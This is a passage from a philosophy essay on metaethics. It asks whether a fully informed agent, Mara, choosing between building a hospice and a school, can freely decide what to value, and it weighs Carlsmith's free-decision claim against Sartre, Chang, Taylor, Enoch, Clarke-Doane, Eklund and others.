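Carlsmith suggests that some things may still be valuable relative to him even if his ideal selves disagree about others, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a person must lose to be bald. Few of his ideal selves, if any, would want to eat as many bricks as possible or fill the universe with helium. If he devoted his life to bricks, nearly all of them would think he had made a mistake, and that seems enough to call it one. He might also reasonably prefer the world that any of them would create to the one he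 would create now without further thought.

This is a sensible fallback, but it depends on which selves are included. Someone could brainwash Carlsmith into loving bricks, and the brainwashed version would endorse the process. Carlsmith excludes that version by considering only his "remotely plausible" ideal selves. An anti-realist can justify the exclusion by saying he would be appalled to become such a person, though his present attitudes then again help determine which idealizations count. This does little harm where those attitudes are as firm as Carlsmith's indifference to bricks. Mara's ideal selves would presumably agree that dying people should have pain relief, but they may disagree about whether to build the hospice or the school.

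## Whether what remains is a decision

If Mara's ideal selves disagree about the hospice and the school, she can't settle the matter by asking what they favour. According to step (5) of Carlsmith's argument, the rest is then up to her. If the free-decision claim is true, her decision makes one of the two projects the right one for her to value.

### Sartre's student

The most famous example of such a decision is in Sartre's lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). During the war, a pupil came to Sartre for advice. The young man's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French in England. But his mother lived only for him, and losing him would leave her in despair. He would certainly help one person by staying, whereas by leaving he might help a whole nation, or he might get stuck in a camp in Spain or spend the war filling in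 forms.

Sartre thinks no doctrine could settle what the student should do. The Christian command to love one's neighbour doesn't settle whether to put a mother or a comrade first. Kant's ethics forbids treating people merely as means, but the student risked doing that to somebody whichever he chose. The student proposed to follow his feelings and stay with his mother if he loved her enough. Sartre replies that only staying could show that he loved her that much, so he couldn't use the strength of his love to decide. Asking a priest for advice wouldn't help either. Some priests supported the resistance and others collaborated, so in choosing a priest he would already have chosen the advice. Sartre told him that he was free and should therefore choose, "that is to say, invent."

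Sartre's student was not fully informed. If he had known that he would spend the war in an office, he would probably have found it easier to stay. But even if he had known exactly what he would achieve in England and what his absence would do to his mother, the doctrines would still have been too general to settle whether he should go, so that part of Sartre's case holds under full information.

The part about feelings is weaker. Kirwin (2019), in *Value Realism and the First-Person Perspective*, mentions the trick of tossing a coin and noticing whether you are disappointed by the result. People can learn something about what they want this way before they act on it. A fully informed student would already know what he wanted, and if he cared more about his mother than about the war, a simple subjectivist would say that this settled what he should do. So the example supports the free-decision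 claim only if nothing in the student already favours one side.

Sartre says that a military leader who has to choose between several plans realizes that the chosen one "has value only because it is chosen." So he clearly means more than that nobody else will decide for the student. If he is right, Mara can make the hospice the better project by choosing it.

R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Suppose someone asks Mara to justify building the hospice. She can describe its effects, then the principles she is following, then the effects of following those principles, until she has described a whole way of life. If the questioner still asks why anyone should live like that, she has nothing to add, because the description is already complete. The questioner has to decide whether to accept that way of life, which Hare calls a decision of principle. He argues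 that calling such a decision arbitrary would be like calling a complete description of the universe unfounded because no further fact could support it.

The comparison shows that Mara has not been careless, but not why she should build the hospice, because she could give an equally complete account of a life built around the school. No two complete and accurate descriptions of the universe conflict, whereas Mara has complete justifications for two different buildings.

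### The agent who keeps looking

Carlsmith's own case for free decision starts with an agent who can't decide what to do. Suppose that people should do whatever they would do if they were fully informed. An agent who believes this becomes fully informed and asks what to do. The answer is whatever a fully informed version of the agent would do, but the agent is now fully informed, so it has to ask what it would do in its own situation. Presumably, it would try to do the right thing, which brings it back to the question of what the right thing is.

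The agent can get out of this by just choosing. On this toy view, whatever the agent chooses will then be right. But someone who has always treated decisions as attempts to match a standard may not know how to choose without one.

Carlsmith admits that more careful versions of idealizing subjectivism can avoid the circle. If value depends on what the ideal self desires, the agent may notice a stronger desire for one option, since people don't have to decide what to desire. So the example doesn't show that every idealizing subjectivist needs free decisions. It does apply to Mara, who wants the two projects equally even when she knows everything.

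He uses the case to distinguish passive from active ethics. A realist is passive because they try to recognize and respond to values that are already there. Many idealizing subjectivists are passive too, but they respond to the ideal self's attitudes instead. In active ethics, some choices create a standard instead of trying to conform to one. Carlsmith calls such a choice infallible in a sense, because there is no earlier standard for it to violate. One reader of the essay objected that this is the wrong word, just as it would be odd to call someone's taste in food infallible. The objection seems right, because calling a choice infallible implies that something could have counted as a mistake.

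Carlsmith concludes that idealizing subjectivism needs to be more like existentialism and less like a poor substitute for realism. He doesn't claim to have explained how a choice can be creative without being arbitrary.

### Creating reasons by commitment

Carlsmith takes the terms "active" and "passive" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, though he says he may be using them differently. Chang has tried to supply the explanation he lacks. *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (Chang 2021) starts from the orthodox view, which she calls the Passivist View, that rational people recognize the reasons they have and respond to them appropriately. On her alternative, the Activist View, rational people also create some of their reasons.

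Someone who is good with numbers has a reason to become an accountant. Some philosophers think this is because accounting would be a valuable career for that person. Others think it is because the person wants to work with numbers. Chang counts both as given reasons, because people cannot change what is valuable or what they want just by willing it. If someone offered you a million dollars to want to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake, you couldn't simply decide to want it.

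Chang's third possibility is that the talent is a reason because the person wills it to be one. She compares this to making up a word and stipulating its meaning, though people who break such a stipulation only break the rules of a game they may have no reason to play. When people will something to be a reason, they put themselves behind it, and Chang thinks this commitment makes it a real reason, which they can be irrational to ignore. Chang argues in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that neither the norms of a practice nor people's interests or values can adequately explain this power to create reasons.

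Chang's main argument in the 2021 chapter is about which choices people face in the first place. Someone lying on a sofa could be choosing between reading and coffee, between two ways of helping people in a disaster, or between a film and a party. She thinks given reasons often allow several of these situations without favouring any. If all reasons were given, a machine could pick one of the permitted situations for each person at random, moment by moment, and nobody's life would be any less justified. She finds that deeply unsatisfying. In her view, people commit themselves to some situations over others, and so make themselves into particular kinds of people.

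Suppose Mara's given reasons support both projects but don't favour one over the other. She can commit herself to the dying, which gives her an extra reason to build the hospice, and she then has most reason to build it. Another person with the same given reasons could commit herself to the children and have most reason to build the school.

It is still unclear why Mara would make one commitment and not the other. Chang accepts that reasons don't guide the creation of reasons, which she describes as "just something you do." But then chance, or something very like it, may determine Mara's choice of commitment instead of her choice of building. Chang can reply that no machine could commit Mara to anything, since a commitment has to be her own. This is a real difference, but it explains Mara's life after the commitment better than it explains how she makes the commitment. If she gave up on the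 hospice after one dull planning meeting, Chang could say that she was ignoring a reason she now had. The next question is why Mara couldn't escape this criticism by withdrawing the commitment as freely as she had made it.

Chang's view does not require anti-realism. She favours a mixture of created reasons and given reasons that come from facts about value outside the agent. If those facts didn't settle the choice between the hospice and the school, Mara could create a reason to choose one, even under realism. And many subjectivists, including Street and Sobel, are Passivists by Chang's definition, because they base reasons on attitudes that people don't control at will. So anti-realism alone doesn't make an agent free to decide what to value, and an agent can have some of that freedom without it. That freedom depends on whether the given reasons, whatever their source, settle the choice.

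Chang also distinguishes her view from existentialism. On standard interpretations, she says, existentialists think there are no reasons, and what people call their reasons is a story they tell after choosing. Sartre's remark about the military leader sounds closer to her own view than this suggests. But in his view there are no given reasons that the choice could supplement, which makes his position much harder to defend.

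### An ideal self like Voldemort

Carlsmith goes further than Chang in thinking that Mara could reject an answer even if her attitudes determined that it was the only one. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, and seemed to assume that he would then have to accept Voldemort's values. Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse, even if every method of idealizing him led to the same result. The result would be one more fact about him, and he would still have to choose how to respond to it.

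Under idealizing subjectivism as Carlsmith defines it, cruelty would then be valuable relative to the friend, and he would be making a mistake by his own standard if he refused to pursue it. But Carlsmith relies on his own more modest version, which lets people choose how much authority to give an ideal self.

That version is more attractive, but it doesn't show that the friend's choice is free of any standard. He rejects Voldemort only because he currently cares about other people. The example gives more support to the idea that present cares can outweigh hypothetical ones than to the idea that people can decide what to value without relying on any cares.

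The example is also about the wrong person for step (5). Carlsmith's argument concerns someone who already has full information, which here is the friend's ideal self, Voldemort. The friend lacks full information and is judging Voldemort from the outside. Telling Voldemort that the rest is up to him would not comfort the friend.

### Advisers without authority

Carlsmith suggests that people who are not fully informed treat their ideal selves as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can leave his body, go anywhere in space and time, and replay history with changes. The ghost isn't much cleverer than he is, but other people's lives, which are hazy to him, are vivid to it. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

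Carlsmith then lets the ghost copy itself, invent technology, meet every actual and possible human being, and found a civilization. After exploring as much as they want, the ghosts report what they value. If he treats their report as the definition of what is valuable relative to him, the old problems return, because slightly different ghosts might have reported something else. If he treats them as advisers, he can learn from them without needing their answer to be the only possible one. He trusts them most at the beginning. As they become stranger, he starts to wonder whether they have gone wrong, and eventually thinks he would be creating an answer to that question rather than finding one.

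Sartre would add that anyone who picks an adviser has already taken a side. This claim is too strong for the early ghosts, since Carlsmith can trust them to see the facts without knowing what they will recommend. It is closer to the truth for the late ghosts. He can no longer judge how well they reason about anything he understands, so deferring to them would mostly express a willingness to be led. A fully informed Mara would get very little from either kind, because she would already know what they had to say.

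### Why the student was torn

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, argues that Sartre's own example refutes him. The student is torn because his mother and his country both have a claim on him. If he had created these claims by choosing, he could escape the dilemma at any moment by declaring that one of them no longer counted. He could also make an agonizing dilemma out of whether to buy an ice cream. The student can do neither, so Taylor concludes that the claims had force before the student chose.

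Taylor calls the attitude behind such claims strong evaluation, which means judging some things to be higher or more worthy than others, not merely wanting them more. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces the term to a 1976 article that Taylor revised as "What is Human Agency?" in 1985. According to Middelkoop, Taylor objects that a radical choice, one supposed to determine what matters, is possible only against a background of strong evaluation that the theory ignores.

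Sartre thinks that what people ordinarily call their will usually reflects an earlier and more spontaneous decision, so he could reply that the student had perhaps committed himself to his mother and his country years before. But if those commitments were also radical choices, it is unclear why he can't cancel one of them now, especially since Sartre insists that a coward can always stop being a coward.

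Taylor seems right about the student, and the same holds for Mara. She didn't decide to care about the dying and the children, and she couldn't end her dilemma by announcing that children don't matter. An anti-realist can say that the two claims have force because of attitudes Mara never chose, so this isn't an argument for realism. It also leaves room for a decision, since both claims can have force before Mara chooses without either being stronger. Chang can accept Taylor's point entirely, since her agents start with given reasons.

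Taylor thinks that people are responsible for their strong evaluations, and that they exercise this responsibility by re-examining them. Mara might ask whether "relieving pain" captures what moves her about the hospice, or whether she cares more that nobody should die alone. If this inquiry told her something about herself, a fully informed Mara would already know it. So if she is still torn, Taylor's alternative cannot help her further.

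### Choosing and picking

If neither claim is stronger, Mara's decision may look no better than a coin toss. *Picking and Choosing* (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, helps here by distinguishing picking from choosing. By their definition, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine which option they take, and pick when they are strictly indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit's example of picking is a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans.

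People also pick for other reasons. Someone who has to open one of two doors without knowing what is behind either can only pick, even if a lot depends on it. Someone booking a hotel may pick one to avoid comparing them all. A fully informed Mara has neither reason, because she knows what is behind both doors and has already made every comparison.

Mara isn't like the soup shopper either, who would take a can that cost a penny less than the others. If a donor gave her an extra £1,000 for the school, that would hardly settle whether to build it. If she had been exactly indifferent, even a small advantage should have been enough. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang rejects the assumption that two things can be compared only if one is better or they are equally good. She proposes that they can also be on a par, in which case a slight improvement to one needn't make it better than the other.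 Parity fits Mara's case, and so does the description an anti-realist might prefer, that it is indeterminate which project her attitudes favour.

So Mara isn't picking in the strict sense, but she isn't choosing either, because no difference in her preferences determines what she does. Carlsmith thinks creative choices differ from mere picking because they don't leave people indifferent. Mara would care about the result, but the man at the two doors would care about his too, so caring doesn't show that a decision had a basis.

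Ullmann-Margalit was more relaxed about this. She suggested that picking may underlie what people are, "at the core of our being." She also used "opting" for a decision likely to change someone's beliefs and values so much that the person "emerges from it a different person." After running the hospice for twenty years, Mara may think it was the obvious choice, but she would probably think the same of the school if she had run that instead. Her later confidence would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that she had chosen rightly.

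### Deliberating without an answer to find

David Enoch, who also questioned why anti-realists idealize, argues against the idea that the answer could be up to Mara. In passages from his 2011 book that Kirwin quotes, he says that people who ask themselves what to do assume that some answers are better than others. They aren't trying to create the best answer, and deliberating doesn't feel like making an arbitrary choice. In his view, people make the decision themselves but don't determine which decision makes the most sense.

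Enoch uses this in an argument for realism. Scientists are entitled to believe in electrons because their best theories can't do without them. Enoch thinks that people can't do without deliberation either, and that deliberation requires truths about what to do that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If both claims are correct, people are entitled to believe in such truths.

Kirwin is a realist and agrees that a person who is deciding is trying to get something right. On her account, someone who tosses a coin and simply obeys it has given up trying to decide what to do. She allows that deciding can take many forms. In her favourite example, from the first *Sex and the City* film, Miranda has to decide whether to go back to her unfaithful husband. She writes a long list of pros and cons, but it doesn't help. Then she notices in a mirror that her coffee has given her a milk moustache, remembers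 her husband once giving himself one to make her laugh, and goes to meet him. Kirwin argues that even here, Miranda is answering the question she had been asking all along.

But Kirwin thinks Enoch moves too quickly from "trying to get something right" to realism. She uses Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else. If Ann has some money, she can deliberate about what to buy. A calculator would help her, but an abacus she can't use would not. She can get the answer wrong even though the standard comes from her own values. Enoch anticipates the reply that desires might be enough for deliberation, and answers that anybody who acts on a desire also judges that it makes sense to do so. Kirwin points out that Street and Christine Korsgaard would agree. For them, such judgements are the source of reasons, and making one is just taking another attitude.

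James Lenman also replied to Enoch, in a 2014 article called "Deliberation, Schmeliberation". The title alludes to Enoch's own objection to philosophers who derive morality from what it takes to be an agent. He had asked why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", who is nearly the same but lacks the moral commitments. An expressivist such as Lenman can raise a similar objection to Enoch. If deliberation by definition involves looking for independent truths, people could "schmeliberate" instead. They could gather information, imagine each option, notice what moves them and form a plan, all without looking for such truths. It is hard to see what they would lose by doing this instead of deliberating. Enoch would presumably say that it would feel arbitrary, but Ann's shopping doesn't seem arbitrary to her.

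So Enoch hasn't shown that deliberators are committed to realism. Even if he had, they might be mistaken. A detective who looks for a murderer assumes that there is one, but may discover that the death was an accident. Enoch's comparison with electrons is meant to rule out this kind of mistake, but it does so only if people can't deliberate without assuming realism.

His observation causes more trouble for the free-decision claim than for anti-realism. The replies on behalf of Ann work because her values favour the calculator. A fully informed Mara knows that hers favour neither project. Both would be better than a statue of herself, but she can't be trying to find out which of the two is right. If Kirwin is correct about what deciding is, Mara has finished deciding, and whatever she does next is something else. A defender of step (5) can call it committing or creating, but then can't also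 appeal to the ordinary experience of making a hard decision, which nearly always includes the sense that one might get it wrong.

### How free the decision is

Coherence limits what Mara can do only slightly. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Suppose she has a ticket to New York and will pay $10 for any swap she prefers. She swaps it for Los Angeles, then San Francisco, then New York again, and ends up with the same ticket and $30 less. She has a good reason to change one of the three preferences, but she can't work out which one from coherence alone.

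Mara is in a similar position. She can coherently put either the dying or the children first. Coherence rules out only certain combinations. Hare thought that a moral principle has to apply to every similar case, so if Mara funds the hospice on the principle that severe pain comes before schooling, she has to accept the same verdict when a stranger faces the same choice. Sartre made the stronger claim that people who choose for themselves choose for everyone. That may suit a moral principle, but it is implausible for Mara's decision. She could build the hospice and still think that another person with the same money and the same divided concerns would do just as well to build the school.

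An anti-realist can't say that coherence binds Mara regardless of her attitudes. But making a decision at all requires some coherence. If she announced that she had settled on the hospice and then, without changing her mind, hired an architect to design the school, we would doubt that she had settled on anything.

Mara's existing cares limit her much more. They exclude both the statue and spending the money on making people suffer. Carlsmith accepts that some choices will fit a person better than others, and that some will be impossible, but he regards these as further facts that the person still has to choose how to respond to. That gives choice too much independence. When Mara considers how to respond to the fact that she cares about the dying, she has to do so from her own point of view, which consists largely of what she cares about. If she could set all her cares aside to choose with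 complete freedom, she would have no reason to prefer a hospice to a pile of bricks.

Mara also can't decide to stop caring about one side. Chang's saucer of mud example shows that people can't choose their desires at will, and Mara's concern for the children is at least as hard to change. She can decide which project to build, and perhaps which of her two concerns to put herself behind. If she builds the hospice, she will probably still feel sorry that she didn't build the school.

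## Whether realism would leave more to learn

Carlsmith's argument implies that a fully informed Mara is on her own because anti-realism is true. If she would be just as much on her own under realism, we could drop premise (2) and keep the conclusion. Most realists would deny that she would be, because they think that one of the projects may simply be better, and that if Mara knew which, she would know what to build.

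### What full information means to a realist

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that goodness is not a natural property, roughly one that the sciences could study. Suppose "good" meant "what we desire to desire". Then it would be as silly to ask whether what we desire to desire is good as to ask whether bachelors are unmarried. But people can ask the first question seriously. Moore thought the same would be true if "good" were defined as any other natural property.

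The usual objection to this open question argument is that people could once seriously ask whether water was H2O, even though it was. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. So a naturalist can admit that Moore's questions are open and still identify goodness with something natural.

According to non-naturalists such as Moore and Enoch, Mara still has more to learn if full information covers only natural facts. But under premise (1) she lacks no fact at all, so she has nothing left to learn under realism either. Under realism, though, the things she knows include the answer, if there is one.

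Frank Jackson, who invented the scientist in the black-and-white room, thinks moral truths require no facts beyond the descriptive ones. In a passage that Justin Clarke-Doane quotes in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Jackson and Philip Pettit say that "fair" picks out a descriptive property because of that property's place in people's shared moral beliefs. Other moral words get their reference at the same time, each depending on the others. Jackson concludes that someone who understood the words and knew all the descriptive facts could work out the moral truths a priori. If Mara's information includes everything that follows from the natural facts, she already has the moral truths. If she is still torn, perhaps neither project is better.

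Both kinds of realist assume that if Mara learned a truth about value, that would settle what to do. Clarke-Doane, Matti Eklund and Shamik Dasgupta have questioned this assumption.

### An open question about moral facts

Moore asked whether things with a given natural property are good. In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) and several papers, Clarke-Doane asks the further question of whether to do what is good. The argument begins with the parallel postulate in geometry, according to which two lines that cross a third must eventually meet if the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180 degrees. This is true of Euclidean lines and false of hyperbolic ones, and no further fact determines which are the real lines. Clarke-Doane thinks that much of mathematics is like this. That would help explain how people have true beliefs about mathematical objects, which cause nothing, since almost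 any consistent theory would be true of some objects.

Suppose that morality works the same way. Besides the property of being what Mara ought to do, there is a similar property of being what she ought* to do. She ought to build the hospice and ought* to build the school, and both facts hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. In geometry, nothing is left to argue about once we have distinguished the two kinds of line. But Mara can build only one of the two, and she still has to decide which. Learning that the English word "ought" refers to the first property wouldn't help her. As Clarke-Doane points out, even someone who knew everything about meaning could tell her only what her words pick out.

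In *The Normative Pluriverse*, Eklund (2020) objects that another property is not a threat merely because it exists. We can define ought+ so that people ought+ to do whatever they ought to do, unless it is helping someone across the street on a Thursday. This property exists if the ordinary one does, but nobody hesitates to help on a Thursday because of it. So Clarke-Doane needs to explain why Mara should take ought* any more seriously than ought+.

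In *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, Risberg (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on rival properties. Morality might require Mara to give all her money away while prudence requires her to keep some for her old age. If she asks which requirement she ought to satisfy, it doesn't help to tell her that she morally ought to satisfy the moral one and prudentially ought to satisfy the prudential one. Many philosophers think a further truth, about what she ought to do all things considered, settles the question.

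Risberg then supposes that this further truth is outrageous. In the example, you could prevent great suffering by lying, but all things considered, you ought to tell the truth. Risberg thinks it would make sense to tell the truth, to lie anyway, or to be unsure what to do, even if you knew every normative truth. On this view, "what ought I to do?" has a true answer, but "what to do?" doesn't, because people answer the second question by forming an intention.

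The example is persuasive partly because the supposed truth is so hard to take seriously. Most readers will go on thinking that they ought to prevent the suffering, even though the example rules this out. It is less persuasive when the truth is easier to believe. If Mara were fully convinced that, all things considered, she ought to build the hospice, and then asked whether to build it, we would probably suspect that she was reluctant or wasn't really convinced.

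### Choosing between normative concepts

Eklund thinks a rival to "ought" is a threat if people could use it as we use "ought". In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), he imagines a community with such a word. They do what they think they "ought" to do and seek to promote what they call "good". But their "ought" applies to different acts than ours, so they might build a school where we would build a hospice. Both communities could be right about every fact they state, and there still seems to be a question about whose concept should guide action.

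This question is hard to ask. If Mara asks which concept she ought to use, the answer may be "ought". But members of the other community can say just as truly that she ought* to use "ought*". If she asks a purely descriptive question, such as which concept is more common, she has changed the subject. An ardent realist, in Eklund's term, thinks there is still a mind-independent answer. Drake (2020), in *Review of Matti Eklund, “Choosing Normative Concepts”*, says this view is motivated by the idea that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting.

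A realist could reply that the role of a word like "ought" determines what it refers to. Anyone who uses a word in that role is then talking about what people ought to do, so if the two communities apply their words to different acts, at least one of them is mistaken. William Fitzpatrick, whom Risberg quotes, doubts that anybody has "the foggiest idea" what an alternative such as "value*" would mean. This reply would deal with the community as Eklund first describes it, but he points out that the same question would come up again if we met people who acted differently and whose concepts were so unlike ours that none matched "ought".

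Eklund also argues that anti-realists face the problem. Clarke-Doane thinks it can't arise for the question of what to do, because an intention to build the hospice excludes an intention not to build it. Eklund replies with a dilemma. If answering the question takes anything less than a decision, there could be a rival question about what to do*, and Mara could be torn between the two answers. If it takes a decision, Clarke-Doane has shown only that believing something is different from deciding to act on it, which many realists already accept.

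In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Clarke-Doane (2024) distinguishes settling a question from being motivated, since a weak-willed person can settle on one thing and feel moved to do another. That is true, but it doesn't answer Eklund, because settling on something still looks very much like deciding to do it. If that is all Clarke-Doane means, the choice is up to Mara only in the harmless sense that nobody else will make it for her.

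If no moral claim is true, as error theorists hold, we have to consider whether to give up moral language, keep it or reform it. McPherson and Plunkett (2025) argue in *After Metaethics* that there are strong reasons to appeal to authoritative norms when choosing between concepts. Some error theorists deny that such norms exist. They can still choose a new way of talking, but it is unclear in what sense they could say we should adopt it.

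### Why value should have authority

In a 2017 article, Dasgupta argues against non-naturalists, who say that goodness is a property unlike any that science studies. Call this property P. As *a critique of Dasgupta's normative argument against moral non-naturalism* explains, he asks why anyone should promote P, finds no answer, and concludes that P can't be goodness. His question doesn't require a rival property or another community. Calling P "goodness" doesn't show why anyone should promote it, just as calling a dog "Judge" doesn't give it the power to sentence people.

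Dasgupta's better-known 2018 paper, *Realism and the Absence of Value*, raises a similar question about metaphysics. According to *Realism and the Value of Explanation* (2023), the 2018 paper targets David Lewis and Ted Sider's view that some properties divide up the world correctly and that theories are better if they use them. Dasgupta argues that nobody has explained why using these properties makes a theory better.

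That makes it risky for a moral realist to appeal to the same idea. A realist might say that "ought" has authority because it picks out a more natural property than "ought*" does. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, answers with Eklund's example of two communities that use the word "tasty" for different foods. The foods that one community calls "tasty" all happen to contain the same chemical element, so its word picks out a more natural property than the other's does. This doesn't show that its members have better taste.

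A non-naturalist can answer Dasgupta more directly by saying that to be good is, at least in part, to be worth promoting. On this view, P is not a neutral property that somebody later labelled "goodness", and anyone who asks why goodness is worth promoting has misunderstood what it is. Matthew Bedke's review of Eklund's book, *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), similarly suggests that people sympathetic to ardent realism will prefer to focus on how normativity appears to us, as guidance with built-in authority.

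This answer doesn't prove that anything has such a property. But on every view, explanations have to end somewhere. If an idealizing subjectivist says that the hospice is valuable because ideal Mara favours it, Mara can ask why ideal Mara's preferences should have authority over her, just as Joe could ask this of galaxy Joe. So Dasgupta's question is a reason to doubt non-naturalism only if some other view has a better answer.

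### Whether "ought" already settles it

The most important realist reply is that there is no gap between knowing what one ought to do and settling what to do. As Derek Parfit pointed out, people who know they should do something can't regard it as an open question whether they should. Risberg agrees, but thinks this is too trivial to help anyone who is really in doubt. The realist can make the stronger claim that "whether to build the hospice" and "whether I ought to build the hospice" are the same question. If Mara knows she ought to build it, she has settled the matter, although she may still be too weak-willed to act.

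Clarke-Doane responds with a dilemma about the word "settle". If the sentence "knowing that she ought to build the hospice settles what to do" states a fact, then there is a rival relation, settling*, and Mara can ask whether to settle the question or settle* it. If the sentence expresses a commitment instead, then something other than a fact has closed the question, as non-cognitivists say.

The first half of this dilemma threatens far too much. The philosopher Sarah McGrath objected that knowing what will happen settles what to expect. If Mara knows that it will rain tomorrow, she doesn't also need to decide whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane replies that facts don't settle what to believe either, at least when people reflect on how to reason. Most people accept that if P is true, and P implies Q, then Q is true. But this rule can fail in a logic that allows some statements to be both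 true and false, so a person can ask which logic to use. On Clarke-Doane's view, agents rather than facts settle such questions.

A realist can accept this. Suppose Mara's choice between the hospice and the school is open only in the way that it is open to her whether to expect rain she knows is coming. Realism then still gives her a great deal. If she refused to expect the rain, we would say she was being irrational, not that the matter was up to her. The realist can say the same if she knows she ought to build the hospice but still treats the choice as open.

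Clarke-Doane has another argument, which would apply even if "ought" had no possible rivals. To decide whether to help a drowning child, people need to know that the child is drowning and that they can help. They don't need to check that helping would be good, and they should help even if, impossibly, it were not good. Bernard Williams said that a person who stops to consider morality in such a case has "one thought too many".

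This is a good description of how decent people respond to an emergency. Mara, however, is torn, and neither the patients' pain nor the children's needs settle her choice the way the drowning settles what to do about the child. It would help her a great deal to know that one project was better. McGrath suggests that moral theories might explain why the right acts are right without having to tell people what to do. Clarke-Doane objects that such theories would then be no more practical than psychology. But a good explanation of why the child comes first might also show Mara which of her two projects is more like saving the child.

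### Not knowing whether realism is true

If realism would make a difference, then it matters whether Mara knows that it is false. Under premise (3), she can hesitate if she might be wrong about an independent truth. "Might" here means that she can't rule it out, whereas premise (2) is about what exists. If anti-realism is true but she isn't sure of it, she can still suspect that she is missing something. Step (4) therefore needs the further assumption that she knows anti-realism is true.

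A defender can say that full information includes this knowledge. But then it would have to include more than the natural facts, because a complete list of those doesn't show whether there are facts about value of some other kind. Mara would also need to know that there are none. She could then stop worrying about them, but nobody who is actually deciding what to value knows this.

In the comments on Carlsmith's 2021 essay, Wei Dai suggested that idealizing subjectivism might be only an "interim meta-ethics", a placeholder until people work out the real nature of morality. Dai compared it to the view that, about mathematics and science, people should believe whatever their idealized selves would believe. That view isn't very attractive now, but it might have been useful when people understood those subjects less well.

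Carlsmith replied that he had once thought of it much the same way. If there are independent truths about value and reflection leads people to them, following one's ideal self will lead to the truth. If reflection might miss them, it is still the best anyone can do. And if idealizing subjectivism is true, the ideal self can't be wrong. But he had become less confident that people can stay neutral in this way, partly because metaethics affects so many ordinary moral questions. He also doubted that "do your idealization procedure" was a well-defined instruction. This second doubt is serious because Mara's ideal selves disagree, and she can't put off the question of realism by following her ideal self if she doesn't know which one to follow.

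Dai then asked why Carlsmith had rejected realism. One of Carlsmith's reasons was that non-naturalists can't explain why people's beliefs about value would match facts of such a strange kind. He thinks the dispute with naturalists is mostly about words. Dai considered the problem for non-naturalists only weak evidence against realism, since there may be an answer that humans aren't clever enough to have found. That is a good reason not to be certain that realism is false, but a weaker reason for Mara to wait, because if people aren't clever enough to find the answer now, they probably won't be next year either.

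Some people think they should act as if realism were true even if it probably isn't. They could make a serious mistake about what matters if it is true, and they seem to lose nothing by looking for an independent truth if there is none to miss.

But looking takes time. Suppose Mara thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that realism is true. If it is, one project is better than the other by 20 units of value, and another year of thought would raise her chance of choosing the better one by 10 percentage points, an expected gain of 2 units. The delay would lose 1 unit, because the town would have neither building for a year. If only the realist possibility counts, she should wait, however unlikely realism is. But Mara cares about the people in the town whether or not realism is true, so the delay loses 1 unit either way, while its expected benefit is only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units. She should therefore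 build now.

The wager mistakenly treats anti-realism as if it meant that nothing mattered to Mara. A realist could rescue it by claiming that independent value is far more important than anything Mara merely cares about. If the better project were better by 200 instead of 20, the expected benefit of waiting would be 2, and she should wait after all. But this assumes that independent value and Mara's concerns can be measured on the same scale, and neither realism nor anti-realism provides a way to do that. If she loses almost nothing by waiting, she doesn't need an exact scale and can sensibly keep thinking. Gloor gives roughly the same advice to people whose values are still unsettled.
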